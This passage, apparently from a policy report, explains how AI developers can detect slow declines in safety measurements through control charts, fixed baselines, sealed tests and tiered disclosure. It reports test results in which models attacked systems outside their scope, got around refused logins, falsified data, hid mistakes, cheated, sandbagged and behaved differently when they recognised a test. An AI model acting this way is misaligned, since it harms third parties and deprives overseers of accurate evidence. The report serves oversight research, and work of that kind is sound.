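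OpenAI has also begun to compare models on a fixed set of real conversations with identifying details removed. Each model continues the conversations from the same point, which removes one source of change in the readings: the new users and tasks that ordinary use brings every month. When a task involves software tools, another model simulates the tools' replies. The company warns that models may notice the simulation, and that its internal workload reflects how its own researchers work.

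Developers paused training in 2026 partly because of incidents and partly on their own judgement. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. InfoCom cites a TechCrunch report that links the pause to a series of safety incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and says it decided to do so independently of any incidents. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Both companies delayed their own work, which counts against the view that developers act only when a rule forces them to. But incidents are a lagging indicator, so developers who wait for one respond later than they would if they acted on the drift that preceded it.

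### What outside assessors can see

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of the internal measurements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gave four organisations access to its models and systems in November 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will see training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions, and will judge whether the safeguards would detect a model that worked against its developer. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

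An assessor would need records of flags and interventions to plot a series. It is less certain whether the assessors will publish one, since each has a separate and limited task. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticises those limits in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI has to approve the employees Apollo talks to in advance, or join the discussion before it becomes substantive.

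OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The restriction matters especially for detecting slow decline. The most useful evidence at Davis-Besse was in photographs, filter changes and cleaning records that nobody had chosen as indicators, and an assessor with a narrow task is unlikely to find similar evidence.

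### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI mostly require frameworks, reports on individual models and incident reports. They require some repetition but don't make developers publish the same measurement over time.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show they comply by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

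The Code sets the strongest requirements for repeated measurement. Between full assessments, signatories must run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define in advance, such as a set amount of time or training compute. They must review their frameworks at least once a year. For their most capable models on the market, they must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. Each update must include a log of what changed and why. An official could use these reports to track a trend if the developer kept using the same tests, but the Code doesn't require this.

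California's SB 53 places its main duties on large frontier developers. They must publish a framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. Having to publish changes should make it harder to change a limit without the public noticing. Before or when they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

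The quarterly summaries are the part of the law best suited to detecting slow change, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. But developers send them to the state, not the public, and the law doesn't require each summary to be comparable with the last. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation, and that is harder to settle when a framework has no numerical thresholds.

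New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Incident reports are a poor substitute for trend data because they cover only events serious enough to meet a definition. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that he described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A total of 80 doesn't show whether incidents were becoming more frequent, more serious or just easier to detect. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year on the critical incidents reported to it. With one reading a year, even a CUSUM would take about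 a decade on average to detect a rise of one standard deviation.

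## Why are trends in AI safety measurements hard to read?

Shewhart designed his charts for factories, where the same machine makes the same part all year and an inspector measures it with the same gauge. AI developers release new models several times a year and revise their tests between releases, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Control charts and CUSUMs still work well for monitoring a single model after its release. An analyst who applies them across several models can easily mistake the effect of a new test for a decline in safety, or miss a real decline.

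### Watching one deployed model

After a developer releases a version of a model, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its responses) usually stay the same, but the conditions in which it is used change. Users bring new kinds of tasks, attackers share tricks, and engineers adjust the filters. The developer can measure safety indicators every week or even every day, so it soon has a baseline.

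Taking readings more often can shorten the time needed to detect a change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which the model continued 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. A monitor flagged 34 of the results, or 0.063%, as serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Suppose a developer checks that many live tasks every week and normally finds 34 flags, with a standard deviation of √34 ≈ 5.8. If the rate rose by one standard deviation, to about 40 flags a week, a standard CUSUM would need about ten readings on average to signal, which would take ten weeks. With one reading per release and five releases a year, ten readings would take two years.

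The developer can also narrow down the cause by replaying a fixed set of attacks against the deployed system every week. Because the model hasn't changed, a shift in the replay results points to the filters or other safeguards. If the replay results hold steady while flags in live traffic rise, the users or attackers have probably changed. OpenAI similarly retests new models against old *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safety training.

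Old attacks reveal little about new ones. A new jailbreak that spreads online can also produce a burst of related flags, which the usual limits don't allow for. A deployed model may also change after launch. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures it published at launch.

### Comparing one release with the next

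Each new release replaces the model that earlier measurements described. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a comparison of three successive OpenAI models. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave the models difficult cybersecurity challenges and counted how often they attacked software projects outside the challenge without being asked. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

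The test put the models in a tempting position, because earlier attempts at the challenge had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the tools and network, so the tested models couldn't reach any real system. AISI had also switched off the safeguards OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. The percentages therefore don't show how often the public version of Astra attacks anyone.

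The difference between Sol and Astra is too large to be chance. AISI wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. If the roughly 500 runs per model are independent, the 23-point gap is about ten standard deviations. Even if all five runs of a scenario ended the same way, leaving only 100 independent results, the gap would still be more than four standard deviations.

The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% was a jump, so a rule for detecting slow drift adds nothing to a single comparison of the two models. The jump also gives no basis for predicting the next model's rate, because the rate did not rise in a series of small steps. Smaller differences are hard to interpret. In an earlier AISI study of cheating in cybersecurity tests, reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol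 in 12.6%. AISI ran GPT-5.4 475 times. If it ran the others about as often, the largest difference is only 1.2 standard deviations, so the three releases showed no clear trend.

Results on different tests can also move in opposite directions between the same two models. Astra behaved much better than Sol on most tests in OpenAI's system card.

| Tester | Behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
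|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Completed attacks outside the challenge | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI | Attacks on decoy systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Attempts to get around a warning or a refused login | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI | Serious flags in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Apollo Research | Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

A developer would have reported very good safety results if it had chosen the decoy test as its indicator, but alarming ones if it had chosen AISI's. The difference is especially odd because both tests gave the model a nearly impossible hacking task and a forbidden shortcut.

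The wording of the instructions explains some of the out-of-scope attacks. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Out-of-scope attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. But Astra never attacked OpenAI's decoys, even though nobody had told it to leave those alone either, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

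The best available remedy is to run the old and new models side by side on the same tasks, as both AISI and OpenAI did. This removes differences between tests, but it doesn't separate willingness from ability. Many of AISI's runs ended because the model got stuck at an early stage or used up its budget. A weaker model that was just as willing to attack would have completed fewer attacks and looked safer. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks helps, though a model may not attempt something it can't do.

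Side-by-side testing can also create a shifting baseline if the developer compares each release only with the one before. Keeping one old model as a permanent reference avoids this until the tasks that matter become too hard for it to attempt. Its clean record on those tasks then provides no useful baseline.

### When the test changes

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The larger collection made the results more precise, but METR describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". Time horizon measures capability, but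 the same problems affect tests of behaviour.

METR then found that it had misapplied regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting the mistake lowered its time horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

An uneven correction changes the trend as well as the level. Suppose the time horizon had seemed to double every four months, so that it grew eightfold in a year. If a correction lowers the latest reading by 20% and leaves the year-old one alone, the growth is 8 × 0.8 = 6.4-fold, and

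doubling time = 12 months / log₂(6.4) ≈ 4.5 months

Progress now looks about a tenth slower, although every model is exactly as capable as before.

AISI's attack test seems to have changed in a similar way within a month. OpenAI's system card of 3 September gave an AISI figure for Astra of 60 runs out of 499, or 12%, when the instructions didn't mention internet access. AISI's report of 28 September gave 29%. AISI had made the simulation more realistic after its earlier tests, which may account for the difference, though the two figures may also count slightly different behaviour. If AISI had tested Astra only on the early version and Sol only on the later one, the rise from Sol to Astra would have looked like 6% to 12%.

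AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use in a test changes both the agent's measured capability and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across its system cards unless they appear in the same table, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. In the Astra card, for example, OpenAI's monitor tracks eleven kinds of misaligned behaviour, up from six, so it will probably find more misbehaviour in the same model. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly.

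A developer can connect an old series to a new one by running the same model on both versions of a test. OpenAI did this when it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to the card. But the change in one model's score can't be assumed to hold for other models. METR's correction affected recent models more than older ones, so adjusting the whole series by one model's change would have given the wrong trend.

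Keeping the raw results helps more with errors in the analysis than with changes to the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to its data and code, so outsiders can recalculate every earlier reading with a new method. If the tasks change, though, somebody has to run the old models again, and METR doesn't have the capacity to test every model even once.

### When the model recognises the test

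*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that, during a single OpenAI training run, the share of test episodes in which the model's written reasoning showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

This can hide a decline in behaviour. If the model recognises the test in a share *w* of runs, the test shows

measured rate = (1 − w) × rate when unaware + w × rate when aware

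Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. The table combines three published rates of test awareness with invented rates of misbehaviour.

| Runs in which the model recognises the test | Misbehaviour when unaware | Rate the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 20.6% | 6% | 4.8% |
| 50.6% | 10% | 4.9% |

The real rate doubles while the measured one hardly moves. No chart of the measured rate could detect this, however many readings it had.

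The 50.6% is Apollo's result for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo told OpenAI that, because awareness was so high and it had only three days for its tests, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The same caution applies to the result on falsified data, where Astra looked about 200 times better than Sol.

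The next release moved in the same direction. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". He also guesses that this awareness lowered the new model's scores on tests of dangerous biological knowledge, where OpenAI found little progress but one outside tester found large gains. OpenAI did find that the earlier Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing, but only when researchers told it to.

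Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Souly and colleagues think that Astra may have carried out some of its attacks because it had worked out that the network was simulated and so nobody would be hurt. If so, the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% partly measures how well Astra spots a simulation. That would be only mildly reassuring, because models can be wrong about this. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

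A tester can exclude runs in which the model mentions the test. OpenAI did this with the replayed coding tasks, where Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol across all the tasks and about 57% fewer in those where neither model showed awareness, so expressed awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

Trends in safety measurements may be hard to read because models can recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of six openly available models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore carry some information about whether they are being tested, although this doesn't show that they act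 on it. If a model's chain of thought becomes harder to monitor, the model could say it is being tested less often even as its actual awareness rises.

Developers can make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognize them. When OpenAI asked another model to tell Astra's replayed tasks from the originals, that model mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a more capable model may notice flaws that this one missed, so the developer has to keep improving the simulation, and each improvement changes the test again.

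### Fewer failures per task, more failures in total

The number of failures can grow even as the failure rate falls, because people use the models more. If a new release halves the rate of serious misbehaviour from 0.14% of tasks to 0.07%, but people use it for more than twice as many tasks, the number of failures still rises. That reduction in the rate is close to the one OpenAI measured between Sol and Astra.

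| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 0.14% | 0.07% |
| Failures per month | 1,400 | 7,000 |

If the failure rate halves while use grows tenfold, the number of failures rises fivefold. To keep failures at 1,400 despite that growth, the developer would have to cut the rate from 0.14% to 0.014%.

Someone choosing between the two models should compare failure rates, since the new one is safer for any given task. But the company's investigators should track the number of failures, because it determines how many they can examine. If they can examine 2,000 a month, they could review all of the old model's failures but will miss 5,000 of the new model's each month.

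Growing use matters most for rare disasters. Suppose one task in 100 million ends in a catastrophe. At a million tasks a month, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 11%. If the risk per task halves and use grows tenfold, that chance rises to about 45%, even though an indicator that tracked only the risk per task would show an improvement.

Even when a report gives the number of tasks beside the failure rate, the trend can be hard to read because AI agents' tasks vary in length. If 1,000 one-hour tasks used to produce one failure, and 1,000 four-hour tasks now produce two, the failure rate per task has doubled but the rate per hour has halved.

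### When the score stops moving

A test is no longer useful as an early warning when almost every model passes it. OpenAI retired two of its tests for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides text in a web page or document to try to take over the model, because recent models scored near the maximum. In a related test, where users try to override the developer's instructions, Astra now resists 99.99% of attacks. At that level, a tester needs about 100,000 attacks to see ten failures, roughly the number needed to reliably detect a doubling of the failure rate. Air traffic controllers have the same problem with mid-air collisions, which are too rare to show a trend, but a developer can pay to run more attacks.

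Giving the attacker several tries makes the differences easier to see. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed at 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If every attack had the same independent chance p of success, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

and the single-attack rates would be only about 2.1% and 0.6%. Real attacks vary in strength, so these are rough figures. Eventually the 15-attack score will saturate too.

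Even a new test can saturate immediately. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. In the results published that December, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra solved all twelve. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive said, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The pass rate went from 0% to 100% without any intermediate scores that could have warned of the jump, and the test can't measure further progress.

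The two Astra models still differed in the effort they needed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Time and cost can therefore keep a saturated capability test useful for longer, though they depend on prices, computing budgets and the software around the model. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. If AISI repairs it, later results will not be strictly comparable with these.

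METR has also been running out of hard tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged task collection as nearly saturated only a month after its release.

A score can also improve because developers have trained towards the test. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were one to four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. Passing one more of these tasks raises the pass rate on them by about seven percentage points. A developer could achieve that by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The post does not show that any developer exploited this weakness.

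According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that models may recognise test questions from their training data or find shortcuts to a passing grade. Anthropic also warned against relying on refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide will score well, but a person in distress may need a sympathetic answer and directions to help. If developers train for more refusals, the score can rise while the model becomes less safe for that person.

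Anthropic recommends new and varied test material. OpenAI built two of its tests for Astra after training had finished, and took half of its fixed set of jailbreaks from an attacking model whose output it had kept out of training. Both precautions make a good score more believable, but a new test has no earlier results to compare with, and it counts as unseen only until its results start to influence training. Results from a fixed test can be compared over time, but they become less trustworthy as models learn the test. Keeping some questions secret and replacing a few at each release is a compromise, although having fewer questions in common makes each comparison noisier.

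Unchanged scores are ambiguous. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean developers are losing ground. That is plausible when models are getting better at recognizing tests, but it is hard to turn into a rule because no one has measured how much scores would have to improve to show that safety had stayed the same.

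## How should AI developers monitor and report slow decline?

AI developers should keep their hard thresholds and add two rules about change. The first starts a review when an indicator keeps getting worse while still inside the green band. The second limits how far an indicator may worsen in total from a fixed baseline. Developers also need to decide in advance how they will respond to each signal, and keep their tests comparable across releases.

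Some of these parts come from published proposals for AI, and others have been used in nuclear power, aviation and medicine. The cap is an inference from how shifting baselines hide decline, and most of the settings below are also inferences. These inferences need trials before anyone relies on them.

### A level, a trend and a total

Suppose an AI developer runs 6,100 test episodes on every release and counts hidden mistakes, meaning episodes in which the model conceals an error from the user. Amber starts at 2.0% of episodes and red at 3.0%.

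| Release | Hidden mistakes | Rate | Change since previous release | Change since release 1 | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 1.00% | | | Green |
| 2 | 67 | 1.10% | +0.10 points | +0.10 points | Green |
| 3 | 74 | 1.21% | +0.11 points | +0.21 points | Green |
| 4 | 81 | 1.33% | +0.11 points | +0.33 points | Green |
| 5 | 88 | 1.44% | +0.11 points | +0.44 points | Green |

The *level rule* is the ordinary threshold. It stays because some readings are unacceptable whatever the trend.

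The *trend rule* is applied to all the releases together. No release differs clearly from the one before, since each step is only about half a standard deviation. But a straight line fitted to the five counts rises by 6.8 failures per release, 2.5 times the slope's standard error. This ratio was only 1.8 after release 4, so a developer who starts a review whenever it exceeds 2 would start one after release 5. Between releases, a CUSUM on weekly readings from the deployed model can also detect slow decline.

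The *cap* limits the total worsening since release 1, in this example to 0.5 points. If the count keeps rising by seven a release, release 6 will exceed the cap, four releases before the first amber reading at release 10. At five releases a year, the cap gives the developer almost ten months' notice of that reading, and the trend rule gives a year's notice.

The closest published proposal for AI is *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026). It proposes that developers maintain a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The evidence falls under three headings: whether the model is capable of causing harm, whether it is inclined to, and whether it would have the opportunity. If the risk under any heading has risen since the last report, the developer would have 14 days to update the safety case.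 Developers would also report quarterly, in case many small changes add up to a large one.

That backstop addresses slow decline directly, but developers compare the risk with that in the previous report, and a quarterly report may largely reaffirm the old safety case if little has changed since then. In the table above, little changes at each step, so every report could reaffirm the one before it while the decline adds up. The guide also judges a model by how much risk it adds to that of publicly available AI systems, which is a moving baseline like the one in OpenAI's framework. A fixed baseline would show the total decline.

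Campos and colleagues describe risk tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities, for instance by accepting more risk from cyberattacks to build a better coding model. The cap likewise sets a budget for worsening, which a new release doesn't reset.

### Choosing the baseline

A developer could game the cap by choosing a bad release as the baseline. To prevent this, the developer should choose the baseline model before seeing the results that will be compared with it, and an outside evaluator should confirm the choice.

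Choosing a baseline is harder when the rate improves. Suppose a new training method cuts the rate from 1.0% to 0.5%. If release 1 remains the baseline, the rate can triple before it exceeds the cap. But lowering the baseline after every good reading would set it too low, because some good readings are luck. With 6,100 episodes each, the lowest of five readings from an unchanged model will be about 0.15 percentage points below the true rate on average. A reasonable compromise is to lower the baseline only after the improvement has held across several releases, and to raise it only through the procedure for loosening a threshold.

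For the most dangerous failures, the developer could release a model only if the test showed, with 95% confidence, that the rise since the baseline was below the cap. In the example, this stricter rule would have stopped release 3, whose rise could plausibly have been as large as 0.52 points. It also removes any advantage from running a small test, because a small test leaves more doubt. However, a model no worse than release 1 would fail about 13% of the time, which is too often for an ordinary indicator.

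### A response for each signal

The table shows what a developer could decide in advance for the hidden-mistakes indicator. OpenAI instead put off deciding how to respond to its Critical level until a model may have crossed it.

| Signal | Response | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Stop using and developing the model further until safeguards or retraining reduce the risk | The hold on development that Campos and colleagues propose |
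| Amber | Add safeguards before any wider release and inform the board | Traffic-light schemes in other industries |
| Rise above the cap | Don't release the model until the board approves a new safety case | Inference |
| Sustained rise inside green | A named person investigates and reports in writing within 14 days | Control charts, with the deadline from Delaney and colleagues |
| None | Include the reading in the quarterly report | Delaney and colleagues |

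Campos and colleagues call the named person a risk owner, a manager responsible for a particular risk. They want a separate executive to challenge the owner's decisions, since a manager who has to meet a release date shouldn't be the only judge of whether a decline matters.

More rules mean more false alarms, and people who get too many will start to ignore them. If the trend rule signals at a ratio of 2, an unchanged indicator sets it off in about 2% of reviews. A developer with twenty indicators and five releases a year should expect about two false alarms a year, which is tolerable. With 200 indicators, it should expect more than twenty, which is probably too many.

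The developer can limit the burden by applying the trend rule only to its most important indicators and charting a combined total for the rest. It can also make the first stage of a review quick. Spiegelhalter and Best recommended starting with the data when the death rate among a doctor's patients set off an alarm, and an AI developer can check the grader and the test environment before it suspects the model. It should record how each review ended, because if nine out of ten find nothing, the rule is too sensitive.

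### Keeping the readings comparable

A *sealed set* is a group of test items that nobody involved in training may see. Developers already keep some tests out of training, but an outside evaluator could hold the sealed items and run them on the developer's machines. The developer would have to keep those runs out of the logs it uses for training, or the items wouldn't stay sealed.

Comparing results on the sealed set with results on items that the developer's staff know also exposes one kind of gaming. Suppose the rate of hidden mistakes falls from 1.0% to 0.6% on the known items but rises from 1.0% to 1.4% on the sealed ones. The most likely explanation is that training has taught the model to pass the known items, which would not be apparent from either rate alone.

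When a developer has to change a test, for example to make the hidden-mistakes test more realistic at release 6, it should run older models on the new version.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Release 1 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Release 5 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Release 6 | not run | 2.2% |

Without the re-runs, the failure rate would seem to have jumped from 1.4% to 2.2%, crossing the amber line. On the new test, release 6 is barely worse than release 5. Both older models fail about 1.5 times as often on the new test as on the old one, so the amber line of 2.0% becomes about 3.0%, and the cap of 0.5 points becomes about 0.75. Release 6 is 0.7 points above release 1, just under the adjusted cap.

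Moving the amber line to 3.0% is legitimate here, but it would look like an attempt to hide a decline if the developer had not published the re-runs. Re-running only one old model isn't enough, because a change may affect recent models differently, as METR found when it corrected its time horizons. If the two older models had given very different ratios, no single conversion would be right, and the developer would have to start a new series and show it alongside the old one where they overlap.

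To re-run old models, the developer needs to keep their weights and the tools and software they used. Eventually release 1 will be too weak to attempt the tasks that matter. Before then, the developer should choose a second reference model and add any worsening measured against it to the total already accumulated. If the total restarted at zero, each new reference model would allow another 0.5 points of worsening.

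Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A developer could measure safety indicators at fixed points in training, at the start of internal use, and at release, and compare each result with those of earlier models at the same point.

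Internal models change continually, so there may be no obvious moment to report on them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report whenever their internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. The paper acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" precisely, and that frequent triggers could tempt developers to rush their reports. A trend rule and a cap would define "significant" numerically for at least some indicators.

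### How many episodes are enough?

The developer in the example runs 6,100 episodes per release because that is about how many it takes to distinguish a failure rate of 1.0% from one of 1.5%. The calculation starts with two choices. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate hasn't risen, and wants an 80% chance, called the *power* of the test, of detecting a rise to 1.5%. If episodes are independent, the number needed for each version is

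n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%.

- (1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 6.18
- 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985 ≈ 0.0247
- (0.015 − 0.010)² = 0.000025
- n ≈ 6.18 × 0.0247 / 0.000025 ≈ 6,100

Smaller differences and rarer failures need far more data.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Episodes per version |
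|---|---|
| 1.0% and 2.0% | 1,800 |
| 1.0% and 1.5% | 6,100 |
| 1.0% and 1.2% | 34,000 |
| 0.10% and 0.15% | 62,000 |

The cap also needs enough data. With 6,100 episodes, an unchanged model would exceed the cap of 0.5 points by chance about once in 360 tests, compared with about once in eight with 1,000 episodes.

Episodes are often not independent. AISI ran each of its 100 attack scenarios five times, and a model that misbehaves in one run of a scenario is more likely to misbehave in the next. If m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them, the required number of episodes grows by a factor of

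1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five runs and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, which raises the number of episodes from 6,100 to about 13,400. Writing new scenarios is therefore better than repeating old ones.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also too high for a developer that compares many indicators. Checking 20 indicators at each of five releases a year makes 100 comparisons, about five of which would be false alarms. Cutting the rate to 0.5% would leave about one false alarm every two years, but would raise the number of episodes needed to around 11,500 per version.

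At a hypothetical price of 50 cents each, 6,100 short conversations would cost about $3,000, which a developer can afford. Long tasks can cost far more. GPT-6.2 Astra's solutions to AISI's Zero Energy test cost a median of $168 each, and 6,100 runs at that price would cost about $1 million. For such tests, a developer has to either accept detecting only larger changes or count earlier steps towards the failure, which happen more often.

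The cost would burden small developers most. They can reduce it by testing one reference model very thoroughly, because once its rate is known almost exactly, each new release needs only about 2,800 episodes to distinguish 1.0% from 1.5%. They can also share a sealed test that an outside body maintains. Delaney and colleagues would match the depth of a report to how much the risk has grown, and would let developers cite recent expensive evaluations that are still valid.

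Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come from setting it up, but did not estimate the cost. Until somebody does, reporting could sensibly start with the largest developers, which already have to send quarterly summaries to California.

### The same indicator, reported twice

A board that receives only colours would read this about release 5:

**Hidden mistakes: green**

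A full entry for the same release could look like this.

| Item | Hidden mistakes, release 5 |
|---|---|
| Rate | 1.44% (88 of 6,100 episodes) |
| 95% interval | 1.17% to 1.77% |
| Level | Green (amber from 2.0%, red from 3.0%) |
| Fixed baseline | Release 1: 1.00% (61 of 6,100 episodes) |
| Cumulative change | +0.44 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.83); the cap is 0.50 |
| Trend signal | Yes, for the first time; +0.11 points a release |
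| Exposure | 40 million user tasks last month, up from 10 million under release 1 |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | 12% of episodes, up from 5% for release 1 |
| Response | Review began on 3 March; the head of alignment testing reports by 17 March |
| Changes to the test | None since release 1 |
| Changes to thresholds | Amber line raised from 1.8% to 2.0% at release 3; the reading is green under both |

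The board can read the entry in perhaps a minute and learn that the rate is tolerable but has probably been rising, that the next release may exceed the cap, and who is looking into it. The interval for the cumulative change is wide, so the true rise could be almost nothing or well over the cap, which a single number would not have shown.

The line on test recognition makes the result more worrying. If the model never hides mistakes when it recognises the test, it hid them in about 1.05% of the other episodes for release 1 and 1.64% for release 5. This rise of about 0.6 points is over the cap. The review lead should look at this first.

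The exposure figure shows how much use of the model has grown, but multiplying 40 million tasks by 1.44% would not give a reliable count of hidden mistakes, because the test scenarios encourage the model to hide mistakes and most ordinary tasks don't.

Twenty such entries would fill many pages, so the board could get full entries only for indicators with a signal, and one line for each of the others with the rate, the cumulative change and the sample size. Any change to a threshold should appear in full, even if no indicator has a signal.

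### Who should see what?

Outsiders need some information so that they don't have to rely on the developer's word, but publishing everything would help attackers and competitors. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests *differential disclosure*, in which different groups receive different information. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all see evidence about risks and safeguards, but only governments would get details of how a developer trains its models. The table adapts the idea to trend data.

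| Who | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | All readings and reviews, but not the sealed items | Continuously |
| Board | Full entries for indicators with a signal, a line for each of the others, all threshold changes | Quarterly, and at once if a reading is red or exceeds the cap |
| Independent evaluator | Raw records, sealed items, old models and access to staff | Continuously |
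| Regulator | The full series, methods and review findings, with sensitive details in a confidential annex | Quarterly, and within 14 days of a signal |
| Public | Rates or an index, intervals, sample sizes, cumulative change, signals and threshold changes | Quarterly |

Staff need broad access to risk information because the person who can explain a trend may work in another team. Campos and colleagues recommend a continuously updated register of risks that every employee can consult. They also warn that managers have incentives to pass on good news, so senior people may receive only a small part of what they need to know. At Davis-Besse, information about the leakage was also lost as it moved up the NRC. The board should therefore receive the evaluator's findings directly, not through the managers whose work was evaluated.

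### Evaluators inside the company

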